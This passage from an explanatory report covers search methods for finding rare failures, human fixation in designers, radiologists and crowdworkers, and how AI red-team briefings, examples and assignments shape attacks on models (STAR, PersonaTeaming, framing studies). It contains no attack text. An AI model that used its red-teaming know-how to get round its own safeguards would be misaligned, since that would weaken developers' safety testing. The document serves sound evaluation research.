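*LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses a language model to improve the feedback by classifying each of the top results as relevant or irrelevant to the query. The system then expands the query with RM3, using only the documents classified as relevant. Like Rocchio's method, RM3 mixes the words of the query with the words of the feedback documents.

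The table shows average precision on three collections with Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, as the judge. In one version the model received only the short query, and in the other it also received the instructions that human assessors had used to decide what was relevant. The last column uses the assessors' judgments instead.

| Collection | Blind feedback | Model with short query | Model with instructions | Human verdicts |
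|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AP88–89 | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.385 |
| ROBUST04 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.239 | 0.275 |
| WT10G | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.212 | 0.283 |

The instructions also sharply reduced the number of queries that feedback made worse, which is good evidence that filtering reduces the damage from irrelevant documents. A stronger model would probably produce results closer to those in the last column, but even a perfect judge would accept every document about Chilean copper mines.

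The language model can also write the feedback itself. In a method called HyDE, it invents several passages that might answer the query, and the system treats them as relevant results. Jedidi and Lin compared this with filtering on 13 search tasks, using nDCG@20, a score for how well the first 20 results are ranked. With BM25, the average was 36.5 without feedback, 37.3 with blind Rocchio feedback, 43.0 when a model filtered the documents, 44.5 when it wrote passages, and 45.2 with both filtering and written passages.

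Invented passages could cover aspects that the first results missed, since the model may know about Zambian mines, but they may also be repetitive. Jedidi and Lin had a language model read search results before it wrote its passages. They compared results from a search that used HyDE with results from an embedding-based search that was less accurate on its own. The less accurate search led to the better final score, 47.3 against 46.1. They suspect that the HyDE results were more redundant, because HyDE's passages tend to cover similar content each time, but they didn't measure this. Otero and Parapar also cite a 2025 finding by Abe and colleagues that expansion with language models fails for unfamiliar and ambiguous queries.

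None of these three 2026 studies measures aspect coverage. Albishre counts how many feedback documents are relevant, and the other two score the final ranking. Twenty documents about Chilean copper mines would get a perfect nDCG@20 if the assessors graded all relevant documents equally. Average precision also counts relevant documents further down, but it can be high even when a small cluster is missing. If a topic had 90 relevant documents about Chile and ten about Zambia, a ranking that put all 90 first and never returned the other ten would score 0.90, probably well above the original query's score.

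Researchers could run a better test with existing data. Assessors have already sorted the relevant Florida emails described earlier into folders by aspect, and researchers could compare average recall over those folders before and after each kind of feedback.

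## How people fixate on failures they already know

People can narrow a search, just as algorithms can. A red-teamer who has just read about one way to break a model may keep writing prompts that work the same way, and a reviewer who finds one fault in a transcript may miss another further down. Researchers have studied similar habits in product designers, radiologists and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online).

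### Copying a flawed example

*Design fixation* is the tendency of designers to stay close to ideas they have already seen. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked student designers to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some also received pictures of existing solutions. These examples had deliberate flaws, and some contradicted the brief (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017, *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*). For instance, the coffee-cup brief, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Students who had seen the pictures tended to repeat their main features, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular ones.

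*Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) notes that experienced designers did this too. It also cites later experiments in which designers copied an example only if it used principles from their own field.

But Perttula and Liikkanen suspect that examples often reduce variety for a simpler reason. Some ideas are so common that most designers will think of them with or without an example. If the example contains one of these ideas, the designer can no longer get credit for it.

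To test this, they gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to think of automatic devices for watering house plants. Eight of the students also received four varied examples, including an electric pump with a timer, and an instruction not to replicate them. The two groups used almost the same number of solution categories, 12.9 and 13.0 per student. The students who saw the examples didn't favour the categories in them either. About 9% of their ideas used a pump, compared with 14% in the other group.

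Students who had seen the examples did produce fewer *new* categories than the others, 6.0 against 13.0, but this follows from the way Perttula and Liikkanen counted. They didn't count a category from the examples as new for students who had seen them, but they counted every category as new for the others. The examples also helped a little, since 13 of the first group's 47 additional solutions came just after a student had referred to an example.

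This experiment had eight students per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and four varied examples may fixate people less than one does. Jansson and Smith's students also used the example's features more often than students who hadn't seen it, so common ideas can't explain that study's main result. People do seem to copy examples, but a repeated idea isn't enough to prove that someone copied it.

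A red team could make the same comparison. If 60% of its testers try a role-play prompt after reading one in their briefing, perhaps 60% would have tried it anyway. The team can check by omitting the example from some briefings. Similarly, testers who have read a list of known failures may report few new ones simply because the list already contains the failures that are easy to find.

### Missing the second abnormality

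Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) say in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that such misses can account for up to a third of certain reading errors, and they review three explanations for them.

The oldest explanation for why radiologists miss a second abnormality is that they stop searching early, because the first seems to settle the diagnosis. The evidence was mixed. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest images with two abnormalities as on images with one. But they could have spent more of that time on the abnormality they had found and less on searching the rest of the image. In a later study of CT scans, which consist of many slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds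 less on the rest.

Another explanation is that finding one target makes people look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when they resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so similarity can't fully explain the misses. The third explanation is that the first target uses up attention or memory. In support of this, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it.

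If the same things happen to people who review AI transcripts, the remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who stops early only needs to read on, but one who has come to look for one kind of fault could read to the end and still find only variants of it. In that case, the team might need a second reader who hasn't seen the first fault.

#### A measure that can create the effect

*A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that some of these misses may be a product of how researchers count them. Researchers usually take the images on which people found the easy target first, count how often those people went on to find the hard one, and compare that rate with how often people find the hard target when it is alone. But the first rate leaves out every image on which the "hard" target happened to be easy and people found it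 first.

Suppose people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and that finding one has no effect on finding the other. In 1,000 images with both targets, they will find both in 585 (1,000 × 0.65 × 0.9) and only the easy one in 315 (1,000 × 0.35 × 0.9). If they find the easy target first in 80% of the 585, that makes 468 images. The usual measure then gives

468 / (468 + 315) = 60%

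which looks like a loss of five percentage points, although there is no effect at all.

Becker and colleagues applied a correction to two of their own experiments, with 59 participants in total, and the effect disappeared. In a third dataset, from another laboratory, it shrank from 1.63 standard deviations to between 0.79 and 0.95 but remained clear.

#### Faces in the forest

In *Satisfaction of search* (August 2026), Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues used this correction in an experiment with semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles. A picture could contain an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. Participants clicked on each face they found and decided when to stop, with an average of 30 seconds available per picture. The researchers made three versions of each main picture so that the hard face was the same whether or not an easy face was present.

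| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face when an easy one was present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Found the hard face after the easy one | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Rate expected after the easy one if it had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Time before giving up, hard face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, easy face found and hard one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

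Both groups still showed the loss after the correction, and both stopped searching sooner once they had found an easy face. The radiologists' 21.2 seconds include roughly four seconds spent reporting that face. Lay participants who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to find more of the hard ones, with a correlation of 0.54. They also tended to show a smaller loss, but this correlation was only −0.32, so search time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the loss between people.

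This is good evidence that early stopping contributes, though Hollingworth and colleagues don't rule out the other two explanations. Stopping early may also have been partly sensible, because in the lay experiment a third of the pictures with an easy face also had a hard one, compared with half of the pictures without an easy face. The researchers didn't tell participants these proportions, but some may have formed a rough idea of them.

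Searching for faces in a forest differs from reading radiographs, and differs even more from reading transcripts. But a review form that asks only whether a transcript is harmful gives reviewers a similar reason to stop at the first fault. A form that asks about each known failure type, and then about any other problems, would be a simple precaution.

### Following the examples in the instructions

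Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied crowdworkers, whose work is closer to red teaming. The workers had written the questions for 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Their instructions included about eight sample questions on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common wording pattern in the samples, such as "How long did…", and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

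On average, 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions shared the dominant pattern. In five datasets the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. For Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the samples asked for a name in nearly the same words, as did 57–60% of the questions collected.

Some of these patterns are ordinary English. One was any question that starts with "What is", "What did" or similar, and workers would have written many of those anyway. So a smaller test by Parmar and colleagues is more informative, because it compares instructions with and without samples. Ten graduate students wrote five questions for each of two tasks.

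| | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| "How long" in questions about the duration of events | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" in questions about who or what a text refers to | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns, duration task | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns, reference task | 5 | 9 |

More than a third of the duration questions used "how long" even without samples, as the common-ideas explanation predicts. With samples, the share was 30 percentage points higher. Ten people is a small group, but the difference appeared in both tasks, and the number of patterns fell by about half.

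Parmar and colleagues also measured how this affects models trained on the questions. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two sizes of T5, a language model from before ChatGPT, on the six datasets where they tested both.

| Training questions | Model | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Only those with the pattern | Smaller T5 | 52.6 | 44.0 |
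| Only those with the pattern | Larger T5 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | Smaller T5 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | Larger T5 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The models did worse on questions that departed from the pattern, especially if they had trained only on questions that followed it. Developers often train a model on the attacks that red teamers found, so if most of those attacks follow one pattern, the training may work less well against others. However, the gaps were much smaller in the larger model, and today's models are far larger than either, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

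Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample from it. A red team could easily do the same in its briefings.

### Giving each red-teamer a different assignment

None of these experiments involved people attacking an AI model, so applying them to red teaming relies partly on analogy. The analogy is strongest for the findings on copying from examples, because red-teamers also write new items from a briefing, and designers and question writers both copied. The radiology results are relevant to people who read transcripts, but have little to do with writing prompts.

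Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that when red teaming is open-ended, testers tend to choose weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

Paying testers for each success could encourage them to repeat attacks they already know. Suppose a company pays $10 for each successful attack. A tester who makes small changes to a known attack gets 20 successes an hour, while one who looks for new failure types finds one in an eight-hour day. The first earns $1,600 a day and the second $10. For both testers to earn the same, a new failure type would have to pay 160 times as much as a variant. Weidinger and colleagues paid their testers for their time, which removes the reward for variants but doesn't add one for new finds.

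Their main remedy is to give each tester a specific assignment. A program randomly filled in a template that specified which rule of the safety policy to make the model break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the template also specified a demographic group. Testers chose their own topic within these limits. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way.

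To measure coverage, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: this exercise, an earlier one by Anthropic, one at the DEF CON hacker convention, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They turned each conversation into an embedding and sorted the conversations into 20 topic groups. The shares below come from their counts.

| Source | Share in its three largest groups | Those groups |
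|---|---:|---|
| STAR | 56% | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine |
| Anthropic | 52% | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime |
| DEF CON | 43% | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and stories |
| Flagged by users | 55% | Advice; images and software; refusals and AI training |

By this measure, STAR was no broader than the open-ended exercises. Weidinger and colleagues describe its clustering in one place as low and in another as similar to that of the others, and the counts fit the second description better. The assignments did clearly steer people, since STAR's largest groups were subjects the researchers had asked for, while the other two exercises concentrated on subjects nobody had set as the main target.

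Steering spread the attacks fairly evenly over the chosen demographic groups, apart from a few for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Because the program combined race and gender at random, the researchers could also see that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference by itself. An open-ended exercise might not have produced enough examples of each combination to show this.

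But assignments can only cover what their designers thought of. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but only 1.3% of STAR's and about 0.5% of those in each of the two open-ended exercises. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the systems, since users could do things that STAR's testers could not, such as upload documents.

The comparison is also a limited test of fixation. The exercises differed in timing, models and aims as well as in assignments. The topic groups include failed attacks too, and one group might hold hundreds of variants of one failure or dozens of failure types. To measure repetition directly, a team would have to sort its testers' successful attacks by cause and count how many repeated an earlier find. It could then give half the testers examples, or pay half of them per success, and see whether the share of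 repeats went up.

### What instructions do to attack success

A larger study, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026), varied the instructions themselves. It first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some included complete worked attacks, others had no examples, and some did not define what would count as harm.

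They then simulated 22,500 attacks. The attackers were AI models, but their instructions came from five real exercises with human testers. A model rewrote each of the five texts for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five target models, refining them as it went. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

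Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These comparisons are weaker than the sample size suggests, because whether instructions included examples depended on which of the five exercises they came from. Other differences between the instructions could therefore be responsible.

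The level of detail in the target is a better test because the researchers set it themselves. The attacker's success rate was 18.3% when the target named only a broad harm, 16.1% when it named a subcategory, and 17.3% when it named one specific harm. For harms to people's autonomy, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the target became more specific. Feffer and colleagues think a narrower target left the attacker fewer productive directions to try.

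They measured success, though, not variety. They suggest that an example helps because it gives the attacker a pattern to imitate. If that is right, the examples that raise a red team's success rate may also make its finds more alike, as the samples did for the question writers. A team that tested its briefings only by success rate would probably keep the examples and not notice the loss of variety.

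### Helping testers out of a routine

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, observed human red-teamers directly, but only 11 of them, all of whom worked in industry on evaluating AI systems. Participants spent ten minutes rewriting harmful prompts by hand, ten with a tool that suggested risk categories and attack styles, and about 30 with a tool that rewrote prompts from the viewpoint of a character, or *persona*, they had described. The last tool also suggested further changes.

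Several participants said that the suggestions helped when they kept returning to the same ideas, even if they didn't follow them. All were surprised by some of the prompts that came from their own personas, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. This suggests that experienced testers get stuck, and that an outside prompt can help. But everyone used the tools in the same order, so practice may explain part of the benefit, and Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether people's attacks became more varied.

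They measured variety only for an automated version, using a score that falls as prompts share more words. The score was 0.592 without personas, 0.670 when a model kept inventing new personas of ordinary users, and 0.553 with one fixed persona, a political strategist. So a fixed persona can narrow the search, although shared wording only roughly indicates whether two attacks exploit the same failure.

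Testers may also leave some failures unexplored because looking for them is unpleasant, a reason that has little to do with examples. In the human sessions, ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and people who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they kept pulling back. Writing as a fictional character could make exploring these failures easier.

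Participants who spent more effort editing the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). These figures are very uncertain because there were only 11 participants, but they suggest that ranking red-team testers by their successes would favour those who kept working on the same prompts over those who kept trying new personas.

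## Exploration bonuses, random draws and lookahead

The obvious way to widen a narrow search is to label some items other than those it currently ranks highest. Researchers call this *exploration*, which means checking an item for what it may reveal rather than for its current chance of being positive. The opposite is *exploitation*, which means checking the items most likely to be positive, as a greedy search always does. Each label can serve only one of these purposes well, so the methods differ mainly in which items they explore and when they stop exploring.

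### The price of random checks

In the three-cluster pool, 40 of the 9,850 transcripts outside A's neighbourhood are positive. If the team spends 20 of its 100 labels on random transcripts from out there, its chance of hitting at least one positive is

1 − (1 − 40/9,850)²⁰ ≈ 8%

Using the same 20 labels near A would have found eight positives on average. A first hit in C takes about 900 random draws on average, compared with the 240 calculated earlier for a first hit in either B or C. When positives are this rare, a few random checks in every batch help very little.

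*Epsilon-greedy* search spreads the random checks over the whole run. At each step it picks a random item with probability ε (epsilon) and the highest-scoring item otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the team again gets about 20 random checks and roughly the same 8% chance. Given enough time, the method reaches every cluster, because any item could be picked at any step. But a random check is as likely to pick an item from an area that earlier labels have practically ruled out as one from an area nobody has examined.

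Random checks can still beat a bad search rule if there are enough of them. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech experiment, labelling 1,000 random comments produced a classifier that recognised 17% of the attacks on groups missing from the seeds, compared with 2% when the labels went to the comments the classifier was least certain about. A thousand random comments contain about eight such attacks, so a hundred contain fewer than one on average.

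### Exploring first, then committing

*Explore-then-commit* puts all the random checks at the start. *Active Covering* (Jiang and Rostamizadeh) analyses a simple version in which the program labels *m* random items, then repeatedly checks the unlabelled item nearest to any positive found so far. If the random sample includes a positive from every cluster, the second stage can work outwards through each one.

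They prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if *m* is no smaller than either of these:

2 log(2c/δ) / (p × log(1/(1 − q))) and 2 log(2/δ) / p²

Here *c* is the number of clusters, *p* is the prevalence and *q* is the smallest cluster's share of the positives. In the three-cluster pool, *c* = 3, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1. For 95% confidence, the first expression gives about 9,100 and the second about 74,000, in a pool of 10,000. The bound is loose. A direct calculation gives about 2,600 random labels for a 95% chance of hitting all three clusters, which is still 26 times the team's budget.

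The full guarantee is about the number of labels needed to find every positive. Jiang and Rostamizadeh measure how many more labels each method needs than an ideal searcher who knows exactly which regions can contain positives and checks everything there. For a pool of *n* items, each described by *D* numbers, random checking can need extra labels in proportion to *n*. A method that ranks everything once, by distance to the positives in its first sample, needs roughly n^(D/(D+1)) extra labels. Explore-then-commit needs roughly n^((D−1)/D), plus its random sample.

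Without constants and logarithms, the extra labels for a pool of 10,000 items in two dimensions come to about 460 for the single ranking and 100 for explore-then-commit. With 100 dimensions, both figures are about 9,100, nearly the whole pool. Jiang and Rostamizadeh expect the real number of extra labels to depend on the number of directions in which the items actually vary, which can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that positives are never too thinly spread within their regions, so it does not cover isolated cases.

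In the image experiments, explore-then-commit beat every alternative for all 26 letters and all ten digits. Those searches started from 100 labels, chosen so that each class was fairly represented, and each digit makes up about a tenth of its collection. The results show that the second stage works well after a good start, but a team looking for rare failures lacks such a start.

### Bonuses for uncertainty

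A more selective method adds a bonus for items that the model is unsure about:

score = p + k × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the estimate *p* could be from the truth, and *k* sets how much weight that uncertainty gets in the score. Suppose two transcripts both have *p* = 0.10. The first resembles dozens of labelled transcripts and has a standard deviation of 0.02, while the second resembles none and has a standard deviation of 0.20. With *k* = 2, their scores are 0.14 and 0.50. A familiar transcript near A, with *p* = 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.04, scores 0.48, so the expert would check the second transcript before it.

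This works only if the bonus measures unfamiliarity. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, tested a bonus of β√(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no label. It depends only on *p*, so the two transcripts with *p* = 0.10 would get the same bonus. It grows with *p* up to 0.5, so it doesn't change the order of the less likely items. With β = 0.3, it changes the ranking only among items with *p* above about 0.92. With β = 0.1, the search found the same average number of positives as greedy search on all six tasks. With β = 0.3, the average differed on only one task, by 0.05. With β = 1, the search found fewer positives than greedy search on four tasks and the same number on two.

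In *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery*, Grespan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used a bonus that does grow with distance from labelled items. They searched for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of another galaxy into arcs or rings, and expected about one in every 10,000. An expert scored 3,000 images from a pool of 3.7 million galaxies. The search found 34 good candidates, whereas 3,000 random images would probably have contained none.

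The bonus itself may contribute little. In a trial on about 40,000 galaxies with known labels, changing the strength of exploration barely changed the number of lenses found. Ranking galaxies purely by how unusual they looked did worse than random order, probably because the most unusual images were mostly artefacts and noise. A pool of transcripts probably has equivalents, such as corrupted logs and sessions in rare languages, and an unfamiliarity bonus would send experts to these first, even when they are harmless.

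The search also missed 83 of the 107 good lenses that earlier surveys had found in the same pool. These typically lay almost as far from the recovered lenses as ordinary galaxies did. Grespan and colleagues examined the surroundings of the nine most distant ones and found no other good lenses. The neighbours mostly resembled the lens's central galaxy, and the arcs had little influence on the distances. In one case, the image processing had almost completely erased the lens. More exploration might have reached a few of these lenses, but finding one would not have led to another.

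Silcock and Löwe's results give another reason for caution. The method that recognised 55% of the attacks on omitted groups trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then checks those that look most clearly unlabelled. Core-Set, which also seeks out items far from the labelled ones, reached only 16%, about the same as random sampling, and Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference. On the easier news task, where exploration wasn't needed, the more successful of the two methods found 83 positives, while checking the most uncertain articles found 219.

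### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* is a less wasteful way to use randomness. It dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, but the standard explanation involves a gambler facing several slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown payout rates. This is called the *multi-armed bandit* problem because slot machines were once known as one-armed bandits.

For each arm, the program keeps a Beta(α, β) distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its mean is α/(α + β). A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β, so the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. At each step, the program draws one random value from every arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw.

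*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy player always chooses the first. Epsilon-greedy divides its random checks equally between the second and third, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. That probability is 82% for the first arm, 18% for the third, and practically zero for the second.

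In a search, the arms can be groups of similar items, but the results then depend heavily on the success rates assumed for unsampled groups. Suppose the rest of the three-cluster pool consists of 65 groups of about 150 transcripts each. With the flat starting distribution Beta(1, 1), a draw for an unsampled group exceeds A's success rate of 0.4 about 60% of the time. One of the 65 groups will almost always have the highest draw, so the search would use practically all of its 100 labels outside A. If the starting distribution instead reflects the 1% prevalence, nearly all the draws for these groups are tiny and the search hardly ever leaves A.

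Grouping also does little to reduce the number of labels needed for the first find. If B and C each lie within one group, checking one transcript from each of the 65 groups has about a 25% chance of hitting either cluster, compared with 23% for 65 random draws. Thompson sampling saves labels once it has some evidence about each group, but that evidence accumulates very slowly when positives are rare.

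Prior knowledge about the groups can help. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used Thompson sampling to choose which of 70 airline customer-service scenarios to rerun with an AI agent. Before each choice, their program estimated every scenario's failure rate from the outcomes so far and from features such as whether the scenario involved a payment. It also weighted each scenario by how serious a failure would be. They tested the method by replaying 824 recorded runs.

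With 50 runs, Thompson sampling achieved 86% of the highest possible score, compared with 25% for running every scenario equally often. Most of that advantage didn't come from Thompson sampling itself, since an epsilon-greedy rule with the same weights achieved 82%. With 300 runs, the gap between the two rules was larger, at 90% against 83%. But failures were common in this test, with 46 of the 70 scenarios failing at least once. The score also gives full credit every time the same scenario fails, so a program can score very well by repeating the first serious failures it finds.

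### Renders's experiment on documents

Renders (2017), in *Active Search for High Recall*, combined Thompson sampling with the greedy search used in legal review. He treats clusters of documents as arms, but the clusters are soft, so one document can belong 70% to one cluster and 30% to another. The search then works as follows:

1. Each cluster *k* gets a distribution Beta(S, F) for its success rate, with S and F both starting at 0.5.
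2. For each choice, the program draws a success rate for every cluster. If the draw is below the cluster's current average, S/(S + F), the program uses the average instead. This makes the sampling *optimistic*: chance can raise a cluster's standing but never lower it.
3. It multiplies each document's score from an ordinary classifier by the average of these rates, weighted by the document's membership in each cluster, and picks the document with the highest product.
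4. After the reviewer has labelled a batch, it multiplies all the old counts by a *forgetting factor* γ and adds the new results, again divided according to membership.

A document has a classifier score of 0.5 and belongs 70% to a cluster with a rate of 0.2 and 30% to one with a rate of 0.8. Its combined score is 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.19. If it turns out to be relevant, the first cluster gains 0.7 of a success and the second 0.3.

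The forgetting factor limits how long a cluster keeps its good record after most of its relevant documents have been found. With γ = 0.95, a result loses half its weight after about 14 batches. When the search stops visiting a cluster, S and F shrink by the same factor, so the cluster's average stays the same but its draws become more variable. A high draw may eventually bring the search back to it.

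Renders tested this on eight legal topics in about 60,000 documents from the energy company Enron, and on six broad classes in about 807,000 Reuters news articles. He chose Reuters classes with at least three sub-classes so that the relevant articles would be varied. Each result is the average of ten runs, each starting from three random relevant documents. The table shows how much of the collection a reviewer had to read to reach a given recall, up to a limit of 40%.

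| Target | Recall | Greedy search | Renders's method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron, topic 203 | 50% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Enron, topic 203 | 85% | more than 40% | 13.52% |
| Enron, topic 203 | 97.5% | more than 40% | 13.8% |
| Reuters, class C17 (funding and capital) | 90% | 7.92% | 8.15% |
| Reuters, class C17 | 95% | 12.27% | 11.9% |
| Reuters, class C17 | 99% | 25.97% | 19.48% |

On topic 203, exploration required about 80 extra documents on the way to 50% recall, but later saved at least 15,000. On class C17, it required about 1,900 extra articles at 90% recall and saved about 52,000 at 99%. In all six Reuters classes, greedy search was ahead at 90% recall and behind at 95%. Renders compares the method to insurance, with the early exploration as the premium.

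The Enron result is less typical. Greedy search reached 85% recall on six of the eight topics, and on those six the two methods were fairly close at that level. On topic 203, Renders's method went from 85% to 97.5% recall within about 170 documents. It looks as if the method found a missed cluster, but a few heavily weighted documents could also explain the jump. The labels came from a sample, in which a relevant document of a kind that earlier searches had never returned counted as many documents. Renders didn't measure recall by facet, which would have helped to settle this.

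A team with 100 labels would use them up before the method helped. Even the easiest Enron topics needed about 170 documents to reach 50% recall, and at that level greedy search needed slightly fewer documents on five of the eight topics. The method can also overlook a distant cluster, because it still multiplies the rate drawn for each cluster by the classifier's score for the document. If 40% of the checks near A succeed, the rate for A stays at about 0.4 or higher, and the rate for any other cluster can't exceed 1. A document elsewhere is therefore chosen only if its classifier score is at least about 40% of the best score near A, which excludes any document that the classifier has almost ruled out.

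### Looking ahead to the end of the budget

None of these rules takes account of how many labels are left. Exploration is more useful with 90 labels to go than with two, because there is more time to act on a discovery. Jiang and colleagues built this into a method they call *efficient nonmyopic search*. If *r* labels will remain after the next one, it scores each item as

score(*x*) = P(positive | *x*) + expected sum of the *r* highest probabilities after seeing the label of *x*

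The second term is the number of positives the team could expect to find if it used all its remaining labels at once on the items most likely to be positive under the updated model. The program calculates this number twice, once as if *x* were positive and once as if it were negative, and averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

Suppose there are plenty of items with a 40% chance of being positive, and one unusual item with a 10% chance. If the unusual item is positive, 30 of its neighbours will rise to 90%. If it is negative, nothing else changes. For up to 30 remaining labels, the scores are:

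familiar item: 0.4 + 0.4*r*

unusual item: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4*r* + 0.1 × 0.9*r* = 0.1 + 0.45*r*

The unusual item scores higher when more than six labels remain. With 30 remaining, it scores 13.6 against 12.4, and with three remaining, 1.45 against 1.6. So exploration decreases as the budget runs out, without anyone setting an ε or a *k*, and the last label always goes to the item most likely to be positive.

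Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on 500 random points in a square, with positives around the centre and in the four corners. The search started at the centre and could label 200 points. A rule that looked only two steps ahead almost never reached the corners. Efficient nonmyopic search explored some of the corners in the first half of the search and left many safe choices near the centre until the second half. On average, it found about 40 more positives than the two-step rule.

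The gains on real data were smaller. In a search for active drug compounds with 500 labels, greedy search found 289 on average and efficient nonmyopic search found 303. With a different chemical description of the same compounds, the figures were 255 and 276. On a collection of metal alloys, a search planned for 900 labels was slightly behind greedy search after the first 100, with 89.0 finds to 90.8, but finished ahead, with 815 to 798. A search planned for 100 labels found 94.5.

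Nguyen and colleagues later compared lookahead with the simpler methods, using 100 labels and starting from one positive and one negative. The table shows the average number of positives found. The lookahead column shows results for efficient nonmyopic search, and the bonus is their β√(p(1 − p)) with β = 1.

| Task | Share of positives | Greedy | 10 random draws first | 30 random draws first | Bonus | Lookahead |
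|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disease hotspots | 10–34% | 48.2 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Clothing images | about 6% | 51.7 | 47.8 | 38.2 | 51.1 | 88.2 |
| Metal alloys | 4% | 88.8 | 81.7 | 65.7 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Drug compounds | 0.5% | 80.7 | 75.5 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 86.8 |

Random draws helped only on the disease maps, where positives were common. On the alloys, every ten random draws meant seven or eight fewer finds. Lookahead did best on all four tasks, and its lead was by far the largest on the clothing images, where the positives were three separate types of clothing. This is consistent with greedy search getting stuck in one small region, though Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many types each method found.

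Lookahead takes much more computation because the program must update the model for each item it considers. For a pool of 6.7 million compounds, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that each choice would take about ten hours. They trained a small neural network to imitate the method, which cut the time per choice to about 37 minutes. Search with the network found 39.8 compounds and greedy search found 36.9, a difference well within the margin of error. With 10,000 transcripts and a simple model, computing time would hardly matter.

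### Why no fast rule is always near the best

Efficient nonmyopic search approximates the optimal search, which would consider every item it could check next, both possible labels for that item, every item it could check after that, and so on to the end of the budget. With *n* items and *r* labels left, the optimal search takes on the order of (2*n*)^*r* steps. That is about eight trillion steps for 10,000 items and three labels, and a number with more than 400 digits for 100 labels.

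Jiang and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time policy (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee an expected number of finds within a constant factor of the optimum. For any fraction of the optimum, even a thousandth, there are pools on which such a policy finds less than that on average.

The proof constructs pools that each hide a large group of positives, whose location is encoded in the labels of a small secret set of items. Without the secret set, the chance of finding the group is vanishingly small. The optimal policy can find the set because it has unlimited computing time to work through the probabilities. A fast policy can query only a limited number of those probabilities and is extremely unlikely to hit any that involve the secret set.

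This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't rule out good results in ordinary searches. Real pools don't usually hide the location of their positives in a code, and nearby items tend to have similar labels. Jiang and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would allow a guarantee. The theorem concerns computing time rather than missing information, since both policies have the same probability model and the same number of labels.

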